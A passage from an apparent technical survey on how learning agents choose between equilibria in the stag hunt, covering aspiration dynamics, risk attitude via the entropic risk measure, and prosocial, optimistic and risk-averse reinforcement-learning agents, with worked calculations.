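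*The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) classifies aspiration dynamics as purely intrinsic and finds that extrinsic dynamics, by contrast, have a ceiling on cooperation. Du and colleagues show that agents who respond only to their own payoffs may still prefer hare.

Du and colleagues also simulated stronger responses, and their condition still predicted the more common action well. However, *Individualised aspiration dynamics* shows that in some multiplayer games strong selection favours a different action than weak selection does.

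### Large populations and strong responses

*Cooperation transitions in social games induced by aspiration-driven players* (Aguilar-Janita, Khalil and colleagues, 2023) studies the same kind of population over a wider range of noise. Every agent plays all the others and compares its average payoff with a common aspiration m. The further its payoff falls below m, the more likely it is to switch strategy. At zero noise, it always switches when its payoff is below m and never when it is above.

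Applied to the running game without noise, this rule gives a simple picture. Stag pays 4x when a share x of the population hunts stag, so stag hunters are satisfied if x is above m/4. Hare hunters are satisfied if m is below 3. The outcomes are as follows (own arithmetic):

| Aspiration | Starting share above m/4 | Starting share below m/4 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | Nobody switches, and the mix stays as it was | Everyone ends at hare |
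| Between 3 and 4 | Everyone ends at stag | Everyone is dissatisfied, and half hunt stag |
| Above 4 | Impossible | Everyone is dissatisfied, and half hunt stag |

With an aspiration just above 3, a population reaches stag only if more than 75 percent of it starts out hunting stag, the same threshold that imitators and best-reply learners face. Higher aspirations raise the threshold, to 90 percent at an aspiration of 3.6. Below the threshold, a population with an aspiration between 3 and 4 ends up evenly split between stag and hare, rather than with everyone hunting hare. The average payoff in that split is 2.5, less than the 3 that everyone would get from hare.

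Adjusting aspirations doesn't help such a population. If all aspirations follow the average payoff of 2.5, they soon fall below the 3 that hare hunters earn. Hare hunters are then satisfied, but stag hunters, who earn 2, are not, so everyone ends up hunting hare (own reasoning).

In Aguilar-Janita and colleagues' stag hunt, the payoffs are 1 for joint cooperation, −0.5 for a lone cooperator, 0.5 for a lone defector and 0 for joint defection. The cooperation threshold is 0.5, so this game is easier than the running game. They simulated populations of 10,000 agents and found that the final share of cooperators can depend on the aspiration, the noise, the starting share and the length of the simulation.

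A small change in aspiration can also sharply change the final share of cooperators. Without noise, a population that starts with 90 percent cooperators ends in full cooperation at an aspiration of 0.84, but in an even split at 0.86, because cooperators initially earn 0.85 (own arithmetic).

When the noise parameter was 0.1, an aspiration of about 0.5 produced the most cooperation, probably because a defector among cooperators earns 0.5. Lower aspirations let defectors become content while others still cooperate, and higher ones make cooperators dissatisfied more easily.

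Noise helps cooperation in this game. Under Aguilar-Janita and colleagues' formula, a large population with an aspiration of 0.45 reaches about 98 percent cooperation from any starting share of cooperators. Dissatisfied defectors raise that share to about half, the threshold in this game, and cooperation can grow from there. With an aspiration of 0.5, only populations that start above about 68 percent cooperation reach about 98 percent, and the others settle near 53 percent.

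The same formula does not give this result for the running game, where half the population playing stag is still far below the threshold of 0.75. With noise of 0.1, no aspiration keeps more than about 51 percent of a large population playing stag in the long run (own calculation).

### Judging one hunt or the average of many

A pair with an aspiration of 3.5 can reach stag from any start if one success is enough to satisfy both hunters. In Aguilar-Janita and colleagues' model without noise, a large population with the same aspiration reaches stag only if more than 87.5 percent of its members start out hunting stag. Population size is only part of the reason. The agents in this model judge an action by its average payoff against everyone, so the few stag hunters who meet each other don't learn that stag can yield 4.

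Suppose instead that each agent hunts with one random partner and judges its action by that single hunt. With an aspiration of 3.5, every hare hunter is disappointed, while a stag hunter is disappointed only if it meets a hare hunter, which happens with probability 1 − x. If disappointed agents switch, the share of stag hunters changes at the rate

dx/dt = (1 − x) − x(1 − x) = (1 − x)².

This is positive whenever fewer than 100 percent of agents hunt stag, so the population moves to stag from any start, including one where everyone hunts hare. From 10 percent stag hunters, it reaches 90 percent after about 9 units of time, with each agent reconsidering once per unit on average. If agents take the wrong action one time in a hundred, the population settles at about 91 percent stag (own arithmetic).

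Lucky meetings help stag spread here, as they did among Robson and Vega-Redondo's imitators. In both cases, agents lose this advantage if they average over many hunts before reacting.

If hunters judge single hunts, their aspirations can also adjust slowly without falling far. When such a population starts with half its members hunting stag and aspirations of 3.5, its average payoff starts at 2.5 and rises above 3 after 2 units of time and above 3.5 after about 7. If aspirations move one percent of the way towards payoffs per unit of time, the average aspiration falls by less than 0.03 before it starts to rise (own arithmetic). Aspirations that adjusted much faster could fall below 3 before the hunters learned to expect more than a hare.

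## Attitude to risk and the choice between equilibria

A best-reply learner in the running game values a 75 percent chance of earning 4 the same as a sure 3. An agent that dislikes risk would take the sure 3, and one that likes risk would take the chance. Attitude to risk therefore changes how confident a hunter must be in its partner before it hunts stag, and this can change which equilibrium a population reaches.

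### Risk in the game, in the agent and in the partner

Risk dominance is a property of the payoff table, so it is the same whoever plays the game. Risk attitude is how an agent values an uncertain payoff compared with a sure payoff equal to its average. Uncertainty about the partner concerns the agent's belief about how likely its partner is to hunt stag.

Two hunters who both put the probability that their partner will hunt stag at 0.6 can choose differently if only one of them likes risk. They can also choose differently when they have the same attitude to risk, if one puts that probability at 0.6 and the other at 0.8. If a hunter is certain what its partner will do, its attitude to risk makes no difference, because each action then has only one possible payoff.

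Despite the name "risk dominance", risk-averse agents favor the maximin action, whether or not it leads to the risk-dominant outcome. In the running game, hare is the maximin action and all hare is risk-dominant, so they pick the risk-dominant outcome. If a hare is worth 1 instead of 3, all stag is risk-dominant, but agents who are risk-averse enough still end up hunting hare.

### The entropic risk measure

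Mohammadi and colleagues, whose analysis of noisy best replies came up in the section on rare mistakes, describe risk attitude with the entropic risk measure. It gives an uncertain payoff R the value

V(R) = (1/β) ln E[e^(βR)],

where E is the average over the possible results and ln the natural logarithm. The formula exponentiates each payoff, averages the results, and converts the average back into ordinary payoff units. When β is positive, high payoffs weigh most in the average and the agent is risk-seeking. When β is negative, low payoffs weigh most and the agent is risk-averse. As β goes to zero, V becomes the plain average. A sure payoff keeps its own value whatever β is.

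For β close to zero,

V(R) ≈ E[R] + (β/2) Var(R),

so a mildly risk-seeking agent adds a bonus in proportion to the variance, and a mildly risk-averse one subtracts a penalty. The next term in the expansion depends on how lopsided the payoffs are. When 75 percent of the population hunts stag, hunting stag has a mean of 3 and a variance of 3, so its value is about 3 + 1.5β. At β = 0.1 this gives 3.15, and the exact value is 3.14. At β = 1 it gives 4.5, which is more than any payoff in the game, while the exact value is 3.72 (own arithmetic). The approximation is only safe for small β.

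The size of β depends on the units of the payoffs. Recording the running game in half-units, as 8, 0, 6 and 6, would halve the same hunter's β.

The measure can also be read as a kind of optimism. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that, for positive β, V(R) is the highest value an agent can reach by altering the probabilities in its favour, after subtracting a penalty for the alteration. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, divided by β. If a hunter with β = 0.61 faces an even chance that its partner hunts stag, its best alteration raises that chance to 0.92, which gives an average payoff of 3.68. Subtracting the penalty of 0.68 gives stag a value of 3, the same as hare (own arithmetic).

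An observer who saw only their choices could not tell this hunter from a risk-neutral one who believes that 75 percent of the population hunts stag when only half does. But an accurate count of stag hunters would change only the risk-neutral hunter's choice.

### How attitude moves the threshold

In the model of Mohammadi and colleagues, one randomly chosen agent reconsiders its action at each step. It will meet a random member of the population, so the population's current mix of actions determines the probability of each payoff. The agent calculates V for each action and usually takes the action with the higher value, but sometimes errs, either at a fixed rate or by logit choice, as described earlier. All members of a population share the same β.

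Stag has the higher value when the share of stag hunters is above

(e^(βd) − e^(βb)) / [(e^(βa) − e^(βc)) + (e^(βd) − e^(βb))].

This is the old formula for the cooperation threshold with every payoff r replaced by e^(βr). In the running game it reduces to

(e^(3β) − 1) / (e^(4β) − 1).

The threshold is about 0.97 at β = −1, 0.75 at β = 0 and 0.36 at β = 1. Near β = 0, each increase of 0.1 in β lowers the threshold by a little less than 0.04 (own calculation).

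A lower threshold enlarges the basin of attraction of stag. At β = 1, 64 percent of starting shares lead to stag, up from 25 percent, and a population that starts evenly split moves directly to stag (own arithmetic). This effect does not depend on errors or a long wait.

Attitude to risk also changes the long-run outcome. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that whenever the payoff-dominant and maximin outcomes differ, there is exactly one value of β at which a large population switches between them. Above this value the payoff-dominant outcome is stochastically stable, and below it the maximin outcome is. This holds for both kinds of error, though the switching value can differ between them. The population size required depends on β and may grow without limit as β approaches the switching value.

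With errors at a fixed rate, the switch happens where the threshold crosses one half. In the running game, this is where e^(4β) − 2e^(3β) + 1 = 0. Substituting y = e^β and factoring out the solution y = 1 gives y³ = y² + y + 1, so y ≈ 1.839 and β ≈ 0.61 (own arithmetic).

Attitude makes no difference to the long-run outcome in games where one outcome is both payoff-dominant and maximin. Mohammadi and colleagues call such an outcome super-dominant, and their example has a = 4, b = 1, c = 0 and d = 2. The first action there pays more than the second both when agents coordinate and when they fail to, so optimists and pessimists both favour it. No stag hunt has this property, because a lone stag hunter always gets the lowest payoff in the table, so every stag hunt has a switching value. If a hare is worth 1, the switching value is about −0.61, the mirror image of the value in the running game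 (own arithmetic).

### An ordinary game with a different table

The logarithm in V does not affect the choices of an agent that simply takes the better action, because ranking actions by V is the same as ranking them by the average of e^(βR), or of −e^(βR) when β is negative. A best-reply learner with β = 1 therefore plays like a risk-neutral learner whose payoffs are 54.6 for joint stag, 1 for stag alone and 20.1 for hare.

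These numbers are easier to compare after shifting and rescaling them so that joint stag is again worth 4 and stag alone 0, which leaves best replies unchanged. The value of a hare is then four times the threshold. The table below shows this value, along with the action that lasts in the long run in a large population (own arithmetic):

| β | Threshold | Equivalent value of a hare | Lasts with a fixed error rate | Lasts with logit choice |
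|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.97 | 3.87 | hare | hare |
| 0 | 0.75 | 3.00 | hare | hare |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 2.18 | hare | hare |
| 0.75 | 0.44 | 1.78 | stag | hare |
| 1 | 0.36 | 1.42 | stag | stag |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.54 | stag | stag |

With a fixed error rate, the population still settles on the risk-dominant equilibrium, as in the classical result, but of a game whose payoffs are adjusted for the hunters' attitude to risk. Risk-seeking hunters act as if a hare were worth less than half a share of the stag, which makes stag risk-dominant in the adjusted game.

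Logit choice is different because it responds to how much better one action is than the other, and Mohammadi and colleagues measure that difference in V, after taking the logarithm. If agents applied the logit formula to the exponentiated payoffs instead, stag's advantage would change linearly with the share of stag hunters, and the switch would again come at 0.61 (own reasoning). Measured in V, the advantage follows a curve whose endpoints are the same for every attitude to risk. The first hunter to err gives up 3 when everyone else hunts hare and 1 when everyone else hunts stag, because its payoff is certain either way.

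At β = 0.75, this makes the two kinds of error favour opposite outcomes. Among 100 hunters, it takes 45 errors to leave all hare and 56 to leave all stag, so stag lasts if every error is equally likely. But hare lasts under logit choice, because the errors needed to leave all hare lose a total of about 45 in V, compared with 32 for those needed to leave all stag (own arithmetic).

For large populations, the condition for stag under logit choice is that its advantage, averaged over all shares from 0 to 1, is positive. In the running game this works out as

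4 / (1 − e^(−4β)) − 1/β > 3.

The left side is 2.993 at β = 0.89 and 3.001 at β = 0.90, so the switch happens just under 0.90. With 100 hunters, it happens at about 0.91 (own arithmetic). For β between 0.61 and 0.90, the long-run outcome depends on how the agents err as well as on their attitude to risk.

### Other forms of risk attitude

The entropic measure is only one way to describe an attitude to risk. Nax and Newton (2019), in *Risk attitudes and risk dominance in the long run*, allow any utility function that rises with the payoff, and ask when an action stays risk-dominant after payoffs are replaced by their utilities. Risk aversion corresponds to a concave function, where each further unit of payoff adds less utility than the one before, and risk-seeking to a convex one, where each further unit adds more.

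One paper proves that a risk-dominant action stays risk-dominant under every concave utility if and only if it is also maximin, and under every convex utility if and only if it is also payoff-dominant. In its model, one player at a time revises their action and errs at a fixed rate, so the risk-dominant outcome is also the stochastically stable one.

Hare is risk-dominant and maximin in the running game, so no amount of risk aversion can turn hunters towards stag. Since hare is not payoff-dominant, some form of risk-seeking will, and the entropic measure is only one that works. Raising payoffs to a power also works if the power is above about 2.4. So does a utility function with a single kink, if a hunter values each unit of payoff above 3 more than three times as highly as each unit below it (own arithmetic).

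An agent can be risk-averse about some outcomes and risk-seeking about others. In prospect theory, which describes how people choose among gambles, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point and become less sensitive further away from it. This makes them risk-averse about gains and risk-seeking about losses. Nax and Newton show that such preferences can overturn an outcome that every concave utility would leave in place. If a hunter takes 4 as its reference point, a hare is a loss of 1 and returning empty-handed is a loss of 4. If the pain of a loss grows with its size raised to a power below one half, the large loss hurts less than twice as much as the small one, and stag becomes risk-dominant (own arithmetic). This hunter resembles the aspiration-based learner who won't settle for a hare, but it weighs chances, whereas that learner reacts to disappointment.

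The utility function may change with the state of the population, for example because hunters come to expect more as more of them succeed. With a fixed error rate, the long-run outcome stays the same if the same action is risk-dominant under every state's utility function. This is because the agents respond to which action is better, and that ordering does not change in the half of the states that matters for the count.

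Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Paranoia*, reach a similar conclusion about risk aversion with a different measure, approximately the mean payoff minus β times the standard deviation. A positive β means aversion, the reverse of the sign convention used here. They prove that any such aversion raises the threshold. In the running game, β = 0.1 on their scale raises it from 0.75 to about 0.79 (own arithmetic from their comparison of the two actions). Their measure fits a single hunt poorly, because at β = 1 and with 10 percent stag hunters it gives stag a value of −0.8, although the lowest possible payoff is 0 (own arithmetic).

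Ganguly and colleagues call it a paradox that caution about an unpredictable partner makes cooperation harder to keep. They propose applying the caution to the learning instead of the payoffs, so that an agent takes smaller learning steps when its partner is hard to predict. The agent then responds to uncertainty about its partner without changing its attitude to risk.

An agent's attitude to risk can also depend on how well it has done so far. In *Risk Preference and Sequential Choice in Evolutionary Games*, Roos simulated populations that play two stag hunts per generation, with payoffs of 8 for joint stag, 0 for stag alone and 4 for hare. A few agents hunt stag first and switch to hare only if they succeed. Against an even mix of stag and hare hunters, such an agent ends with 12 half of the time, 8 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, while a steady hare hunter always ends with 8. Both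 average 8, but the conditional agent is more likely to end with more than the hare hunter than with less.

That is an advantage if agents copy whoever did better, regardless of by how much. For lotteries with the same odds, Roos reports that it is also an advantage if larger leads count for more, but less than proportionally. Under replicator dynamics, where leads count proportionally, the advantage disappears. The stag hunt simulations compared replicator dynamics with copying whoever did better, in 200 runs each, starting with 3,000 stag hunters, 3,000 hare hunters and 30 conditional agents. Populations ended in full cooperation significantly more often when agents copied whoever did better, because the conditional agents multiplied early and gave the stag hunters partners. The threshold in that game is 0.5, close to where the populations started, so a small increase in cooperation was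 enough. In the running game, a conditional agent facing an even mix would end with 7 half of the time and with 4 or 0 otherwise, while hare guarantees 6. It would be ahead and behind equally often, and the population would start well below the threshold (own arithmetic).

### Mixed attitudes, two populations and more actions

Mohammadi and colleagues assume a single β within each population and leave mixed attitudes as an open question. The thresholds already show that a mixed population can stay split. If half of a population has β = 1 and the other half β = 0, the first half hunts stag once the overall share of stag hunters is above 0.36, and the second half only once it is above 0.75. When the first half hunts stag and the second hunts hare, the share is 0.5 and nobody wants to change. The risk-seekers (β = 1) then earn 2 on average and the others 3. Risk-seekers can get the rest of the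 population to hunt stag only if they make up more than three quarters of it (own arithmetic).

The paper allows attitudes to risk to differ between two populations whose members meet only each other. If everyone hunts hare, play shifts to stag when enough members of one population choose stag by mistake to make it the better reply for the other. With a fixed error rate, the outcome depends on whichever population needs fewer such errors to cause a shift. For two equally large populations playing the running game, stag lasts if their thresholds add up to less than 1. If one population is risk-neutral, with a threshold of 0.75, the other needs a β above about 1.4. If one is more cautious, with a β of −1, the other needs a β above about 3.4 (own arithmetic).

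Mohammadi and colleagues simulated a game in which two populations want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. Population 1 gets 7 if both choose the first action, 1 if it chooses the first action alone, and 4 from the second action whatever population 2 does. Population 2 gets 5 if both choose the first action and 6 if both choose the second. Each population had 100 agents and began evenly split between the actions. Each setting had 250 runs of 1,500 individual revisions, counted across both populations. As population 1 became more risk-seeking, more runs ended at the outcome it prefers. The change occurred near the β at which the error counts tie, which is about −0.23 if population 2 is risk-neutral and about 0.29 if population 2 has a β of 1 (own arithmetic from their formula). The second value is higher because risk-seeking strengthens population 2's preference for its own favoured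 outcome.

For logit choice in two populations, they prove only that a super-dominant outcome lasts whatever the players' attitudes to risk. The general case is open because the probability of an error in one population depends on the state of the other, and the most likely route between outcomes is hard to find.

For games with more than two actions and a fixed error rate, they give a sufficient condition. If coordinating on one action pays δ more than the most any other action can earn, a large population settles on that action when β is above (ln 2)/δ. This is because a risk-seeking agent with at least an even chance of a payoff a values the gamble at a − (ln 2)/β or more, however bad the other outcome. If hunters in the running example could also hunt boar, worth 3.5 to each when all hunt boar, deer at 4 would have a margin of 0.5, and the population would settle on deer at any β above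 about 1.39 (own arithmetic). A matching condition holds for strongly risk-averse agents and an action that offers good protection.

A four-action game with a population of 20 illustrates both conditions. One action earns 10 if everyone takes it, and no other action can earn more than 7. Another always earns at least 2, and the other actions earn 0 against it. By the formula, β above 0.23 is enough for the first and β below −0.35 for the second, and the exact long-run distributions moved in these directions.

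For the running game, the condition gives 0.69, a little above the true value of 0.61. The condition doesn't include the payoff of a lone stag hunter. If that payoff were −100 instead of 0, a hunter with β = 0.7 and an even chance of a partner would still value stag at 3.01 and prefer it to a sure hare (own arithmetic). For a risk-neutral hunter, the same change raised the threshold chance of a partner to 0.99. Strongly risk-seeking agents cooperate because they almost ignore what happens when cooperation fails. This does them no harm once everyone hunts stag, but it makes them dangerous to deploy with partners who do not adapt. Against a fixed population in which 40 percent hunt stag, a hunter with β = 1 would keep hunting stag and earn 1.6 on average, although it could earn 3 by hunting hare (own arithmetic).

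### Do the payoffs already contain the attitude to risk?

In game theory, the numbers in a payoff table are usually von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which are defined so that an agent ranks gambles by their average utility. If a share of the stag has utility 4, a hare 3 and nothing 0, the hunter is indifferent between a sure hare and a gamble with a 75 percent chance of a share of the stag and otherwise nothing. A hunter who prefers the hare at those odds has different utilities. On this reading, the payoffs already include the hunter's attitude to risk, so adding a β would count it twice.

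The objection is correct if the payoffs are utilities. A best-reply learner with β = 1 is then, by the equivalence above, a risk-neutral hunter in another stag hunt, and the result for a fixed error rate adds nothing to the classical result.

The objection doesn't apply when the numbers measure something material, such as kilograms of meat, money or points. Two hunters who face the same quantities can then rank gambles over them differently, so it makes sense to ask how that difference affects the outcome. *The Effect of Changes in Risk Attitude on Strategic Behavior* (Weinstein, 2016) studies this by holding preferences over definite outcomes fixed while varying preferences over gambles. It finds that under extreme risk aversion or extreme risk-seeking, all equilibria of nearly every two-player game are close to ones in which nobody randomizes. The running game shows the same pattern, since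 its mixed equilibrium lies at the threshold, which moves towards 1 as β falls and towards 0 as β rises.

Under logit choice, however, the logarithm in the entropic model affects the error rates, so the model is not just ordinary play with a different payoff table. Someone who accepts utilities as the right description of the agents would have to decide whether errors depend on differences in utility or on differences in V, and the concept of utility does not settle which.

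Artificial agents often fit the material reading. A designer sets a reward for each result, and the standard training objective is the average reward, which corresponds to β = 0. A designer who replaces the average with the entropic measure, as Zhang and colleagues do, adds an attitude to risk that the rewards did not contain. They note that other methods, such as learning more slowly from bad surprises than from good ones, introduce a similar optimism without being described in terms of risk. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), agents reached hare instead of stag when they were more risk-averse, and in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* (2022) risk-averse strategies also took the safe option. The game in the 2026 paper pays 2 for a hare and 4 for a share of a stag, so its risk-neutral threshold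 is exactly one half and the slightest attitude to risk could tip the long-run balance, whereas the running game needs a β of at least 0.61 (own arithmetic).

Whether a given β has the predicted effect on such agents depends on two details. The first is whether the designer has already made the rewards nonlinear, for instance by using the logarithm of a quantity, because β then applies to the transformed rewards. The second is the stretch of play to which the agent applies the measure. If it judges the average of ten hunts with ten different partners, luck largely cancels out, and a β of 1 has the effect that 0.1 has on a single hunt, with a threshold of 0.71. If it judges the total from ten hunts with one partner who either always or never hunts stag, luck does not cancel out, and a β of 0.1 has the effect that 1 has on a single hunt, with a threshold of 0.36 (own arithmetic).

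## Experiments with reinforcement-learning and language-model agents

The equations in the earlier sections describe agents that can hunt stag simply by choosing to. Reinforcement learners often also have to learn how to hunt stag, for instance by crossing a grid and reaching the same square as their partner at the same moment. Researchers have tried to make these agents cooperate by changing their rewards, how they weigh good and bad results, and how fast they learn from each.

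### Rewarding an agent for its partner's success

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, trained agents that count their partner's reward as well as their own. An agent with prosociality α maximizes

(1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward.

A selfish agent has α = 0, and an agent with α = 0.5 weighs both rewards equally. The cooperation threshold becomes

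[(d − b) − α(c − b)] / [(a − c) + (d − b)].

In the running game this is 0.75(1 − α), so equal weighting cuts the threshold from 0.75 to 0.375.

Equal weighting reduces the loss from a failed stag hunt. An agent that hunts stag alone gets nothing, but its partner still gets 3, so the agent values the outcome at 1.5. That is 1.5 less than joint hare hunting, whereas a selfish agent would lose 3. Equal weighting also increases the gain from joining a partner that is hunting stag. If the agent takes a hare instead, its partner gets nothing, so the agent values that outcome at 1.5 too. Joining the stag hunt therefore gains it 2.5, compared with 1 for a selfish agent (own arithmetic).

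Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that when a designer controls only one of the two agents, making that agent prosocial enough can make stag the only outcome the pair converges to. The prosociality required depends on the game. In the running game α has to be 1, so the agent must ignore its own payoff entirely. In the easier stag hunt with payoffs 4, 0, 3 and 1, an α of one third is enough, because an agent that hunts stag alone raises its hare-hunting partner's payoff from 1 to 3 (own arithmetic).

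Less extreme prosociality still makes agents more likely to settle on stag. In the running game, two selfish belief-based learners of the kind discussed earlier reach stag from about 8 percent of starting points. The share rises to 31 percent if one agent weighs its own and its partner's rewards equally, and to 78 percent if both do (own arithmetic).

In the experiments with a simple payoff table, the agents learned by policy gradient. Each agent received 2 if both hunted stag and 1 if it hunted hare, while the payoff for hunting stag alone, g, varied across experiments. Pairs of selfish agents often failed to learn to hunt stag together. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though it didn't guarantee success.

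That near-equality probably depends on g, the payoff for hunting alone. If two gradient learners learn at equal speeds and both start at a 0.5 probability of choosing stag, a selfish pair reaches stag only when g is above 0. A pair with one prosocial agent reaches it when g is above −1, and a pair with two reaches it at any g. The running game is this game with g = −2 and 2 added to every payoff, so both agents would have to be prosocial to reach stag from that start (own calculation).

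### More partners, and hunts that agents must discover

A single prosocial agent has less influence in a larger group, unless the others all depend on it. Peysakhovich and Lerer placed five agents on networks where each agent took one action against all its neighbours. In a star network, four outer agents each played only with the agent in the centre. Making the central agent prosocial greatly increased the chance that the whole group would settle on hunting stag. In a fully connected group, one prosocial agent had little effect.

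This follows from the payoffs of the running game. Each outer agent in the star is willing to hunt stag once the central agent does so reliably. The central agent needs all four neighbours to hunt stag before it prefers stag if it is selfish, but only two with equal weighting. In the fully connected group, a selfish agent that sees one prosocial agent hunting stag has a stag-hunting partner in only a quarter of its games, and it would need three quarters to be indifferent (own arithmetic).

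In the weak-link game, agents coordinated poorly even when all five were prosocial. Each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and receives A times the lowest effort in the group, minus a penalty for its own effort. Everyone does best when all five choose 5, but any effort level they all choose is an equilibrium. Over 100 runs per setting, coordination on 5 stayed poor even when A was high.

Suppose A is 2 and the players start by choosing among the six levels at random. A player who raises its effort from 1 to 2 gains only if all four others are at 2 or higher, which happens about 20 percent of the time. For the increase to be worthwhile, a selfish player would need that chance to be 50 percent, and a player who gives equal weight to its own reward and the group average would need it to be 30 percent (own arithmetic). The players therefore start by lowering their effort, and each reduction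 makes high effort less worthwhile for the others.

Peysakhovich and Lerer also trained neural networks in games where hunting takes a sequence of moves. The agents started with random behaviour and learned by playing each other. Two of the games took place on a five-by-five grid and ran for 200,000 episodes:

- In Markov Stag Hunt, each plant an agent picks up is worth 1. The stag is worth 5 to each agent if both step on it together, but an agent that steps on it alone loses points. The stag moves towards whichever agent is nearer.
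- In Harvest, a young plant gives 1 to the agent that picks it. A mature plant gives 2 to both agents, so both gain by waiting, unless one of them picks too early.

Making both agents prosocial generally helped in both games, while making only one prosocial helped in Harvest but made little difference in Markov Stag Hunt. In Harvest, random movement often brings an agent to a mature plant, and once one agent waits there, the other can easily learn to wait too. In Markov Stag Hunt, the stag usually reaches the agent it is chasing while the other agent is elsewhere. The chased agent gets hurt, so even a prosocial agent learns to avoid the stag. In a version where the stag ran away, the agents never learned to hunt it because they seldom stepped on it together by accident.

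A payoff table can't show this difficulty. What an agent learns about hunting stag depends on how its early, unskilled attempts turn out, and those outcomes can differ greatly between two games with the same payoffs at both equilibria.

In two further games, agents could vary how long they cooperated. In Escalation, agents earn a point each time they step together onto the next marked square. If one breaks the streak, its partner receives a penalty that grows with the streak's length. A version based on the video game Pong works similarly, and agents learn it from the screen image. Payoffs in these games changed smoothly with risk and prosociality because agents could settle on a streak of intermediate length, whereas in Markov Stag Hunt and Harvest they tended to cooperate either always or never.

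Prosociality also has drawbacks, which Peysakhovich and Lerer acknowledge. A partner can exploit a prosocial agent if the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. With payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, equal weighting makes cooperation the better action whatever the partner does, so a selfish partner can defect and leave the agent with 0 every round. Even in a stag hunt, a partner that never adapts is a problem. If the partner in the running game hunts stag half the time regardless of what the agent does, an agent with equal weighting keeps hunting stag and earns 2 on average, when it could have earned 3 by hunting hare (own arithmetic). The agent also has to know its partner's reward, which a designer who controls only one agent may not be able to observe.

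### Optimism about returns

An agent that gives more weight to good results can become more willing to hunt stag, even if it doesn't care about its partner. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* models this with agents that learn the probability of each return, not just the average. Each agent multiplies the probability of every return at or above its current average by a weight w, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one. The agent is optimistic if w is above 1 and pessimistic if w is below 1.

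In the running game, the optimistic value of stag against a partner that hunts stag with probability p is 4wp / (wp + 1 − p). Hare is still worth 3, since it has only one possible payoff. Stag is better when

p > 3 / (3 + w).

The threshold is 0.43 with w = 4 and 0.92 with w = 0.25. A pair that starts at one half moves towards stag only if w is above 3 (own calculation, for immediate rewards). At w = 3, an agent acts as if the odds of a successful hunt were three times those in its experience.

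The paper's own stag hunt has a neutral threshold of 0.5, so even the slightest optimism leads an evenly balanced pair to stag, and the slightest pessimism leads it to hare. The paper maps the average path of learning for pairs with weights of 0.25, 1 and 4, and finds that optimism enlarges the set of starting points that lead to stag, while pessimism shrinks it. Because it doesn't simulate individual runs, it can't show how often bad luck would lead an optimistic pair to hare.

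The paper also proves that, in a choice between two gambles, the weight w has the same final effect as optimistic learning, in which the learning rate for good surprises is w times the rate for bad ones. Earlier methods such as hysteretic Q-learning also use a higher rate for good surprises, and they improved coordination in several tasks, including one where predators must work together to catch prey.

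Unlike prosociality, optimism does not lead agents to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because it leaves the temptation to defect in place. In simulations, optimistic agents always ended in mutual defection. Their willingness to defect does protect them from the exploitation that a prosocial agent risks when its designer has misjudged the game.

Optimism that helps two agents find stag could still make them worse at other things they have to learn. In one of the paper's tests, an agent chose between two gambles that each paid +1 or −1. When the chances of winning were 30 and 10 percent, the agent performed best with a weight of about 5. The best weight fell to about 0.2, which is strongly pessimistic, when the chances were 90 and 70 percent.

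### High returns or protection from an unreliable partner

*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* uses a grid version of the stag hunt. Two agents move on a nine-by-nine grid for 75 steps. Hares are close to where the agents start, and stags are in the corners. When both agents carry an animal and stand next to each other, either can trigger an exchange, which gives each agent a reward of 4 if both carry stags or 2 if both carry hares. If the animals differ, the agent with the hare gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Both then start again with empty hands, so they can complete several hunts in an episode.

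In this experiment, the algorithm estimates what each combination of actions is worth to each agent, then computes both agents' strategies together, so the agents don't learn independently. It assumes that each agent makes some errors and guards against a less favourable mix of partner actions than expected. The experiment therefore tests which equilibrium the computation selects more than whether separate learners would learn to choose stag.

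After 5,000 training episodes, the less risk-averse pairs hunted stag and reached team returns near 60, while the more risk-averse pairs hunted hare and reached about 20. Two comparison algorithms without risk aversion also settled on stag, with returns in between. If the returns are plain sums of payoffs, 60 corresponds to seven or eight stag exchanges per episode and 20 to five hare exchanges (own arithmetic). On that assumption, the more risk-averse pairs completed fewer hunts even though hares were closer, so their choice of animal explains only part of the gap.

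The next test paired each agent with an unreliable version of its partner, which with some probability took a fixed action, such as always moving in one direction, instead of the one it had learned. As this happened more often, the stag hunters' returns fell sharply, while the hare hunters kept most of theirs. This is expected from the payoffs, since a hare is worth the same whatever the partner does.

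The comparison measures each agent against its own return with a reliable partner, which may overstate the benefit of caution. A pair of stag hunters that earned 60 would have to lose two thirds of its return to fall to the 20 that a cautious pair earned from the start (own arithmetic). A designer who cares about the total return should prefer stag hunters unless the partner is very unreliable, though one who needs a dependable minimum may reasonably prefer agents that hunt hare.

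Risk aversion worked better in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. With a partner that misbehaved 30 percent of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60 to 80 percent of their return, while risk-neutral and the least cautious agents kept less than 40 percent. Cautious agents also often earned two to three times as much as partners trained with a different algorithm. Both cooks receive the same reward for a delivery, so this difference presumably comes from the smaller rewards for intermediate steps, and it doesn't show that the pair delivered more soup.

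The experiments used a single random seed, so another training run might end differently. The paper also uses its risk parameter, τ, inconsistently. A larger τ means more risk aversion in the formulas, but the paper describes agents with a small τ as the cautious ones in the experiments. The formulas give a cooperation threshold for this game of about 0.53 at τ = 0.05 and 0.88 at τ = 1 (own arithmetic), so agents should be more likely to hunt hare at τ = 1. But agents with τ of at least 0.5 hunted stag, and those with τ of at most 0.05 hunted hare. These results fit the theory only if the experiments reversed the meaning of τ.

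### Learning cautiously from a partner that is still learning

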